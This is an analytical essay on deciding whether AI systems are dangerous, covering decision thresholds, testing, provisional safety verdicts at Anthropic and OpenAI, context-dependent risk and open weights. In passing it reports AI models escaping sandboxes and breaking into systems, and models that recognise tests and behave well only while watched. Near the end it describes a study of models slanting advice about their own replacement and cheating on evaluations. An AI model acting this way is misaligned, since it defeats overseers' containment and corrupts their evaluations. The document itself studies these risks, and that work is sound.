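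Some of the disagreement about weights is factual. Suppose one extra point in biology adds 2 expected deaths and one extra point in cyber adds $30 million of expected damage. Those amounts are empirical questions, but how much money is equivalent to a death is a value judgment. At $15 million per death, the two points deserve equal weight, and at $5 million the cyber point deserves three times as much. Two people who agree on the harm per point but still choose different weights can therefore see that they disagree about the dollar value of a death.

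People who disagree about how much weight to give biology may not need to resolve the disagreement. If cyber and AI research share the remaining weight equally, F ranks above G whenever biology gets more than about 41% of the total, so someone who would give biology 50% and someone who would give it 80% can agree on the ranking. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which may give very different estimates of annual damage but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

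Even with better weights, a weighted average of scores can also hide a severe danger in one domain. Across three equally weighted domains, a system that scores 10 in biology and 0 elsewhere has about the same average as one that scores 3.3 in each. If only scores above 8 make a mass-casualty attack feasible, the average hides the fact that only the first system could enable one. Converting each score into expected harm and then adding up the harms is safer, because being harmless in one domain doesn't undo harm in another. The total will still be too low if the dangers make one another worse.

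*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks without producing a total. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. The paper classifies each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback. Most of these dimensions have no "more dangerous" end, so neither dominance nor weights would make sense for them.

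Distinguishing between kinds of danger helps in choosing precautions. For intentional harm, Chin suggests measures such as checking customers' identities, and for unintentional harm, improving accountability and studying the causes of past incidents. The choice between filtering a system and holding it back similarly depends on the kind of danger as well as the amount.

Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Chin classifies weapons risks as "internalized", meaning they mostly affect those directly involved in the activity, but the victims of a biological attack would mostly be bystanders. For gradual loss of control, Chin lists the cause as competent AI and the effects as first-order in the summary table, but describes both as variable in the detailed discussion. Chin also assigns no probabilities or severities, so a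 developer could use the scheme to list possible precautions but would need other evidence to decide whether any of them were worth taking.

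## Must the verdict be yes or no?

An evaluator who can't tell whether a system is dangerous can leave the question open and ask for more evidence instead of guessing. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile. A machine that sorts post, for example, can read most addresses and reject the illegible ones, passing them to a person. Engineers call this a reject option.

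Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs t. If the machine picks the most probable class, its expected loss is its chance of being wrong, which is one minus that class's posterior. Abstaining is better when this is more than t, so Chow's rule is:

Abstain when the largest posterior < 1 − t

If abstaining costs 0.1, the machine should answer only when one class has a posterior probability of at least 90%. With two classes, the larger posterior can't be below 50%, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.5.

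The penalty for abstaining also determines how many cases the machine will leave unanswered to avoid one mistake. At the 90% boundary, one answer in ten would be wrong, so the machine leaves ten borderline cases unanswered for every mistake it avoids. It could avoid all mistakes by never answering, so a low error rate means little without the abstention rate.

### Testing as a third option

In the standard case, the two mistakes have different net costs, 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Suppose the developer can also run a single test that costs 0.3 units, including any loss from delay, and always reveals whether the system is dangerous. The developer would then restrict a dangerous system, for a loss of 1, or release a safe one, for no loss. If p is the probability of danger before the test, the expected losses are:

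- Release: 21p
- Test: 0.3 + p
- Restrict: 1

Releasing is better than testing when 20p is below 0.3, which means p is below 1.5%. Testing is better than restricting when p is below 70%. The developer should therefore release the system below 1.5%, restrict it above 70%, and test it in between. The upper cutoff is Chow's 1 − t, with t = 0.3. The lower cutoff would be 30% if both mistakes were equally bad, but it is a twentieth of that because a miss is 20 times worse.

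Without the test, the developer would restrict every system with a posterior above 4.8%, but with the test available, they restrict an untested system only if its posterior is above 70%. A cheap, reliable test therefore makes it much harder to justify restricting an untested system.

The first section took 1,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, and compared policies that applied a lenient or a strict cutpoint to a danger score. The new test allows two better policies.

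| Policy | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Restrict everything | 1,000 |
| Restrict whatever the lenient cutpoint flags | 650 |
| Run the new test on everything | 400 |
| Run the new test on whatever the lenient cutpoint flags | 364 |

The last policy is best because only 1.1% of the 455 unflagged systems are dangerous, which is below the 1.5% needed to make testing them worthwhile.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one missed 10% of dangerous systems and flagged 10% of safe ones, the expected loss from testing would be 0.4 + 2.9p, and the testing zone would shrink to between 2.2% and 21%. A developer who thought a system was 30% likely to be dangerous should then restrict it without testing it first.

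A milder restriction can also be a middle option. Suppose some safeguards add a loss of 0.1 units on any system and reduce the harm from a dangerous one from 21 units to 1. The expected loss with safeguards is then 0.1 + p, where p is the probability that the system is dangerous. The developer should release the system without safeguards if p is below 0.5%, add them if p is between 0.5% and 90%, and withhold the system if p is above 90%. The arithmetic is the same as for the test, but the developer doesn't learn from the safeguards whether the system is dangerous.

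Testing can postpone the final verdict, but the developer must still make a yes-or-no decision on whether people can use the system during the test. Suppose the test takes three months and the losses in the standard case build up evenly over a year. Keeping the system available during the test has an expected loss of 21p/4, and keeping it restricted has a loss of 1/4. Restriction is better when p is above 1/21, the same 4.8% cutoff as before.

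### Claude Opus 4

AI companies sometimes announce that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. If they then treat the model exactly as they would after confirming the capability, the announcement is a yes at a low probability cutoff. It is a third verdict only if they treat the model differently.

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than the ASL-2 set its earlier models had needed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

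Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out.

Anthropic's policy already covered this situation. It required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, just as the factory must show that its light bulbs are good. For the choice of safeguards, then, "cannot rule out" counted as a yes at a low cutoff.

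A low cutoff is reasonable when safeguards impose little burden. The main safeguards for Opus 4 were classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic expected them to add a moderate amount of computing and to block some legitimate requests. If that burden is as small as the one in the example, a 0.5% chance of danger would be enough to justify them.

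But Anthropic also kept testing Opus 4 and said that it might return the model to ASL-2 if the results were reassuring. It had no such plans for a model that had definitely crossed the threshold. The verdict was therefore a provisional yes. Anthropic did firmly conclude that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference is small for someone using the model but matters more to a government or a rival company. If a company adds safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, outsiders learn from its announcement only that the chance is above 5%. A government that would impose costly rules only above 50% still wouldn't know whether to act.

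Anthropic found this to be a problem in practice. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to take precautions too. In a February post about the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its case had been weak because it was itself uncertain. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

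### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

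OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring Astra for risky actions during training and testing, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firm yes on 1 September.

By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might already have seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened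 operating system from an ordinary user account. The definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, so deciding that these examples justified a yes still took some judgment.

For 25 days, then, OpenAI gave Astra much of the treatment that a Critical model would get, kept it from the public and ran tests that could settle the question. This is close to the testing zone in the example. (Some of the delay had another cause. OpenAI also paused part of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

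OpenAI released Astra despite the yes verdict. It concluded that its safeguards had become good enough, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI was making Astra available to more people while growing more certain that it could be dangerous. This was consistent because the verdict was about what Astra could do, and the safeguards had improved in the meantime. But someone who knew only that Astra was Critical could easily have guessed wrong about whether OpenAI would release it.

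### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In its safety test summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

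The CB-1 verdict is still a precaution. Anthropic applies it to Opus 5.5 because the model is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated as reaching CB-1. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. The doubt about Opus 4 has therefore lasted for more than a year, and Anthropic has extended the precaution from old models to new ones. The inference doesn't make the CB-1 verdict any more certain, but it is sound, because if an earlier model was likely enough to be dangerous to need safeguards, so is a model that is at least as capable.

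The verdict on CB-2 doesn't have to be yes or no. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that a non-expert would not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human experts. Yet Anthropic gave it a broader set of biology safeguards than CB-1 alone had required for other models.

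| Model | Released | Ability to help with new weapons | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Below Opus 5 | Standard |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Similar to Opus 5, or below | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | | Standard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Modestly above Opus 5 | Expanded |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Similar to Fable 5.1 | Expanded |

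All five models have the same official verdicts, yes for CB-1 and no for CB-2, so the verdicts alone don't predict which safeguards a model gets. The expanded safeguards are a third treatment for models that Anthropic places below CB-2 but doesn't want to treat like the rest. One could equally say that these models get a yes, at a lower cutoff, on whether they might help with new weapons, since any middle zone is the range between two cutoffs on the same scale.

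Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, the newest of the five, because it is not among the most capable models. A developer using the three-zone rule would do much the same, because an expensive trial with human experts is unlikely to change the decision when a model is clearly weaker than others that fell short of CB-2.

The expanded safeguards in the middle treatment restrict biology that is useful for medicine as well as for weapons. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says that users of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with these safeguards, reported that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. These are false alarms, but each does much less harm than withholding the whole model would.

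### Levels, tiers and staged access

OpenAI's framework has three possible results in each domain: below High, High and Critical. An evaluator still chooses among them by answering two yes-or-no questions. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised in biology, OpenAI answered yes to High and no to Critical.

OpenAI sometimes gives the first answer in advance. When its models were improving quickly at hacking, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High capability level. As with Anthropic's CB-1, the company doesn't need to settle the question if it is willing to apply the safeguards anyway.

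The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also has several classes. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It requires some other systems, including chatbots, to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. OpenAI's levels rank models by capability, with Critical above High, but the Act's classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, may have both the high-risk duties and the duty to disclose that it is an AI.

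Each of the Act's classes also has its own yes-or-no test. A use on the high-risk list can be exempt from the strict duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

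Adding a class makes mistakes smaller, because a system just on the wrong side of a line gets the next treatment up or down instead of the opposite one. Borderline cases remain, though, and systems can now fall near an additional line. Each line also needs its own cutoff, based on how much the treatments on either side differ in their drawbacks and in the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, the cutoff was 0.5% for adding safeguards and 90% for withholding the system.

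A developer can also vary how many people get access. Anterola and colleagues model this by multiplying the expected harm from public online access by a number that depends on the type of release. The multiplier is 1 for public online access and lower when only vetted users get access. It can be above 1 for a model anyone can download, because people can copy it and remove its safeguards.

Suppose that limiting a system to vetted users reduces its expected harm to a tenth but gives up benefits worth 0.5 units, and that withholding it completely still results in a loss of 1 unit. If h is the expected harm from public release, limited access has an expected loss of 0.1h + 0.5. The developer should release the system publicly when h is below about 0.56, limit it to vetted users when h is between 0.56 and 5, and withhold it when h is above 5.

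OpenAI did something like this with Astra. It planned to release the model widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more people working on defence. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Anthropic releases one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to approved customers.

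### Putting off the decision

One objection to middle answers is that they let companies avoid a decision. "We are still evaluating" can be true for years, and nobody can prove it wrong.

The companies' policies give some grounds for this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying in advance what they will be. Under such a policy, a company can leave a question open without breaking any commitment.

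The reply is that the decision rule can include the loss from delay. Suppose each round of testing adds a loss of 0.3 and has probability q of giving an answer, and a round without an answer reveals nothing. The developer will then need 1/q rounds on average. For a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous, testing until there is an answer has an expected loss of 0.3/q + 0.1, while restricting it now has a loss of 1. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if q is above one third. The expected loss from testing is 0.7 if q is 0.5, and 1.6 if q is 0.2.

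An uninformative round leaves the developer in the same position as before, so the same comparison applies every time. Someone who wants one more round after several failures should be able to explain why they expect the next one to go better.

Slow tests are also less valuable. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Suppose a system will be obsolete in a year and its developer restricts it during a nine-month test. If the system proves safe, the developer can lift the restriction for only the last three months, which avoids a quarter of the loss from restricting it all year. At a 10% chance of danger, the test saves 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 units on average. A test that costs more than that might still be worthwhile for what it reveals about later models. If the trial showed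 that an old model had crossed CB-1, for example, Anthropic could stop relying on precaution for every model at least as capable.

The rule also depends on whose losses it includes. A company that is holding a model back loses sales every day, so it has a strong reason to finish testing. If the company is already selling the model with provisional safeguards, a firm answer may bring it little, even if the public and other companies would benefit from knowing. OpenAI settled the question about Astra within a month, before it began selling the model. Anthropic began selling Opus 4 with the question open, and 16 months later it still wasn't fully confident that any of its models had crossed a very similar threshold. The comparison is only suggestive, because hacking is much easier to test, since experts can let a model attack a real browser but can't let it help someone make a real weapon.

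Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous does less damage if the company has said in advance how it will treat the model in the meantime. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 required the stricter safeguards for any model not shown to be far enough below the threshold. If the rule had instead treated uncertain cases as below the threshold, the models would have had weaker protection during the same 16 months of uncertainty, and Anthropic would have had less reason to look for an answer.

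## Does danger belong to the system or to its use?

In the standard case, releasing a dangerous system does 21 units of harm no matter who uses it or why. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved customers do things with their models that the public can't, which makes sense only if the harm depends partly on the user.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, which means tricking people by email into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, as many ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so preventing a model from writing phishing emails would require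 preventing it from writing any emails.

They see the same pattern in biology, where most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary ones about growing cells or handling materials. In disinformation, someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards.

### A detector with no evidence

A model that decides which requests to refuse is itself a detector. If marketers and criminals ask for the same email, the request has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model can only write the email for everyone or for no one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests comes from a criminal, helping a criminal causes a net loss of 100, and refusing an honest user causes a net loss of 1. Over 1,000 requests, answering everyone causes a loss of 100 and refusing everyone causes a loss of 999, so the model should answer.

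Refusing everyone can also be the better policy. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented. They still think refusing all requests for nude images is worthwhile, because the relative harm of the two kinds of error is different there. If refusing a harmless request counted as a loss of 0.05 units instead of 1, refusing everyone would have a total loss of about 50, half the loss from answering everyone.

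Defences outside the model often have better evidence. An email scanner can check the links in a message. A company that hosts a model can look at all of an account's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging one request at a time. If each of 100 independent requests is only 5% more probable from a malicious user than from an honest one, the full set is about 130 times as probable from a malicious user.

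Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. They also accept two exceptions within misuse, sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text, because these are a problem whatever the user does with them. They still see value in red teaming and want it to give early warning of what attackers could do, so that others can prepare defences.

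Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions make sense at the model level, while others belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. This claim about where to put precautions can be true even if danger depends on context. A pill's danger depends on who swallows it, but the manufacturer can still put a child-resistant cap on the bottle.

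The phishing argument also gets weaker as a system does more of the work itself. A model that only writes the email has no access to the attachment, but a system that also picks the victim, takes over the account and copies the files has direct evidence of most of the crime. Some harm also happens without a malicious user. Anthropic says one of its outside testers saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but filtering out malicious users would not have prevented it.

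### Fragile glass

A glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. Philosophers call fragility a disposition because it concerns what the glass would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Danger can be understood in the same way. On this view, a system that would explain how to make nerve gas if asked is dangerous even if nobody ever asks.

The dispositional view explains why it makes sense to test a system before anyone uses it, but it still needs a context. Almost anything breaks if someone hits it hard enough, so "fragile" has to mean something like "would break under an ordinary knock". Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone can misuse any model. To call one model dangerous and another safe, an evaluator has to say which users and circumstances count.

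Some dispositions also depend on things outside the object that has them. A key can open a particular door until someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Similarly, a model that can break into a browser through a known flaw can't get in that way on a computer whose owner has installed the fix.

One function can express both views. Let h(s, c) be the harm that system s does in context c, where the context includes the user, the tools and safeguards around the system, and the state of the world's defences. The system alone determines its disposition, which is the function that gives its harm in each possible context. But a single figure for harm also requires a specific context, so the state to be judged is the pair (s, c).

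If the evaluator knows the system but not the context, the expected loss becomes:

Expected loss of an action = Σ L(action, s, c) × P(c | action)

In the last term, the developer's choice of who gets access changes which contexts are likely. Under the earlier rules, the developer's action had no effect on the probability of each state. Restricting a system avoided the harm from a dangerous system but didn't make the system any less likely to be dangerous.

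### One context, the average or the worst

Traditional safety engineers start by specifying where and how a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

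Developers of general-purpose models work on upstream safety, mostly by testing what a model can do. McDermid and colleagues note that downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours, while attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that whether this success rate is unacceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream tests largely leave out.

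Fixing the context works only if someone can keep the system in it. Engineers sometimes try to analyse a component for every possible use, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to an axle or in some combination. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

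An evaluator who can't specify the context of use can average over the likely contexts or prepare for the worst one. The table lists the harm a system would do if all of its use were of one kind, and the average weights each harm by that kind's share of use.

| | Supervised office use (70%) | Unsupervised public use (29%) | Skilled attackers (1%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry assistant | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 | 60 |
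| Companion chatbot | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

Restricting either system has a loss of 1. A developer who considers only office use would release both, and one who considers only the worst case would restrict both. One who uses the average would release the chemistry assistant and restrict the chatbot.

The average is the right figure if the weights are right, but before release the weights are partly guesses. If attackers accounted for 2% of use instead of 1%, the chemistry assistant's average would rise to 1.2 and the developer should restrict it too. The worst case doesn't depend on weights, but someone has to decide which contexts to include. If they include every conceivable user, almost any general-purpose tool, even an email program, counts as dangerous.

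### Why open weights push towards the worst case

The average in the table assumes that harm is proportional to use. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that one attacker could use to cause a disaster. Suppose one user in a million would carry out an attack that does 21 units of harm, and further attacks would add no harm. The chance of at least one attack among n independent users is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

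| Users | Chance of an attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 63% | 13.3 |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | 21 |

The developer should restrict the system if it would have more than about 49,000 users. This assumes the loss from restriction stays at 1, although restricting a popular system would usually lose more benefit. With enough users, the average case and the worst case are almost the same, because someone will find the worst use.

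Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has a similar effect even if few people download them. Anyone with the weights can copy the model, remove its safeguards, train it further and build it into automated attack tools, as Anterola and colleagues point out. The developer can no longer monitor requests or close an account, and can't take back the copies if someone discovers a new way to misuse them. An evaluator therefore has to consider what a skilled attacker could do with the model once its safeguards are removed, now or several years later.

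The worst case is still only an upper limit. The attacker may not exist, or may have the model but no laboratory.

### Multiplying by the release condition

Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier for each type of release, which is a simple way to include context without listing every user. Suppose public online access to a system would do 2 units of harm, and withholding it would cause a loss of 1.

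| Release | Multiplier | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Public online access | 1 | 2 |
| Open weights | 3 | 6 |

The system is the same in all three rows, but the harm is less than the loss from withholding it in the first row and greater in the other two. The developer should give it to vetted users, as long as excluding everyone else loses less than 0.6 units of benefit. Anterola and colleagues call release conditions "constitutive rather than incidental" for this reason.

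Their own multiplier for open weights is 2. When access is limited to vetted users, the multiplier depends on the attacker. They use 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Two systems can therefore be equally harmful under public access and still need different treatment. If each would do 20 units of harm, one through ordinary fraud and the other through attacks by states, vetting would reduce the harm to 0.02 for the first and 1.8 for the second. If withholding either system would cause a loss of 1, vetting is enough only for the first, because the second would still do more harm than that.

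Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. They calculate effective access from the share of attackers who get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. They then add leakage, for example from theft. If leakage alone were 2%, no amount of vetting could meet the 1.5% target.

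Anterola and colleagues chose these multipliers for illustration, as they did many of their other inputs. They describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and they count only the harm from attackers, not the benefit from defenders who use the same model. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion is much less sensitive to these choices than the conclusion that vetting would be enough.

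### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the public and restricted versions of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos to certain US organisations at launch, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

A third way to use Mythos 5.1 is through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, but Claude Security limits them to this task and doesn't let them ask Mythos for anything they like.

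The safeguards let Anthropic replace one decision about the whole model with many decisions about individual requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5, part of an earlier pair released in June, passed risky requests to a weaker model. After complaints about false alarms, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards for the 5.1 release. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests because its greater hacking ability calls for a wider safety margin.

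Anthropic also has to choose which version to test. It tests Mythos to find out what the weights can do, and Fable to find out what the public will experience. It bases its verdicts on chemical and biological weapons on Mythos, so they describe the model's ability without Fable's safeguards. Even small changes of context affect the results. When Anthropic tested Mythos in its own chat app, the app's safety instructions improved the way the model handled harmful requests.

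Whether a judgment of danger should take safeguards into account depends on the decision being made. Someone who stole the weights would get the full ability of Mythos without the filters around it, so Anthropic should decide how well to guard the weights based on what the model can do without those filters. When deciding whether to offer Fable to the public, Anthropic can take the safeguards into account, as long as they are hard to get around.

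### A test is also a context

Kaur says that the rate at which a model does harmful things in testing is not a property of the model, because it also depends on how testers try to elicit harm, which answers they score as harmful, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these can change the rate without changing the model.

A scorer who counts incomplete instructions for making a poison as dangerous will report a higher rate of dangerous outputs than one who counts only complete instructions. Including incomplete instructions makes the event more common, so studying it takes fewer trials. But the two scorers are counting different events, and incomplete instructions may do much less harm.

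Kaur gives a real example of how much it can matter whether we count prompts or responses. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and reported that four of them (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response matters more for release because users receive responses.

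The prompts may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the attack prompts are unlike real attacks. But it takes further argument to infer from a clean test result how often the model will do harm in normal use.

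An attack that usually succeeds against dangerous systems is still a weak test if it succeeds almost as often against safe ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of safe ones, five independent failures have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.13. That is slightly weaker evidence of safety than a single failure of an attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. To estimate the success rate against dangerous systems, Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

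This check is unreliable if the system recognizes the test and changes its behavior. Suppose 80% of dangerous systems recognize every test and behave well, while the attack still works on 90% of the rest. A dangerous system then has an 82% chance of passing, and a safe system has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.91, compared with 0.11 if no system recognized the test. Repeating the test can't bring the ratio below 0.8, because at least 80% of dangerous systems would pass every time. With the standard case's threshold of 0.45, no number of passes would justify release.

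The test measures h(s, c), the harm from system s in context c, for one context, but the developer needs to know it for another. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise only for the test context. The evaluator would need a test that the system can't distinguish from real use, or evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as proof that it lacks the ability needed to cause the harm.

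### Compared with what?

A system may also look dangerous because it helps with something people could already do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology:

Marginal harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In 2024, they reported that open models added little risk when used to automate searches for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The first finding may no longer hold. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model before 2026 had completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Mythos Preview has since completed it in six of ten attempts.

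People disagree about which baseline to use when measuring the harm a new model adds. For its High threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its hacking threshold, Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor include existing AI models in the baseline. If the expected harm was 10 units with the tools of 2021, is 14.5 with today's models and would be 15 after a new release, the new model adds 5 units by OpenAI's baseline and 0.5 by Narayanan and Kapoor's. If restricting the model would cause a loss of 1 unit, the developer should restrict it under OpenAI's baseline and release it under Narayanan and Kapoor's.

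The advantage of a fixed baseline is that the standard doesn't loosen as the world gets more dangerous. If ten companies each release a model that adds 0.5 units of risk, every release passes a test against the current level, although together they add 5. Allowing all ten is still right if the harms simply add up, because restricting them would cause a loss of 10 units to prevent 5 units of harm. A developer deciding about one model needs to know what difference that model will make, so the tools of 2021 are the wrong baseline.

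(A fixed baseline can also be hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 as their figure for cybercrime without AI, although some of that crime probably already involved AI.)

The current baseline causes problems when the harms overlap. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Releasing either one would let attackers do 5 units of harm, and releasing the second would add none. Withholding each model causes a loss of 1. If each company expects the other to release, each correctly concludes that its own model adds no harm, so both release and the total loss is 5. If both withheld their models, the total would be 2. Neither company can achieve that alone, because withholding only one model would raise the total to 6. A regulator with authority over both companies should therefore compare releasing both models with withholding both.

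## Where should the line be drawn?

Once an evaluator has settled the context and the baseline, someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. This would be easy if AI systems fell into two groups with a gap between them. A line anywhere in the gap would sort every system the same way, so nobody would have to defend its exact position.

### Is there a natural gap?

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models for deception, cheating on evaluations and similar behaviour. Each model was given 1,052 invented scenarios, including one in which it advises on its own replacement and could slant the advice in its own favour. Another AI model then checked the answers and written reasoning against a list of warning signs for each scenario. The score is the weighted share of warning signs present, from 0 to 1, and a score above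 0.3 normally counts as a detection.

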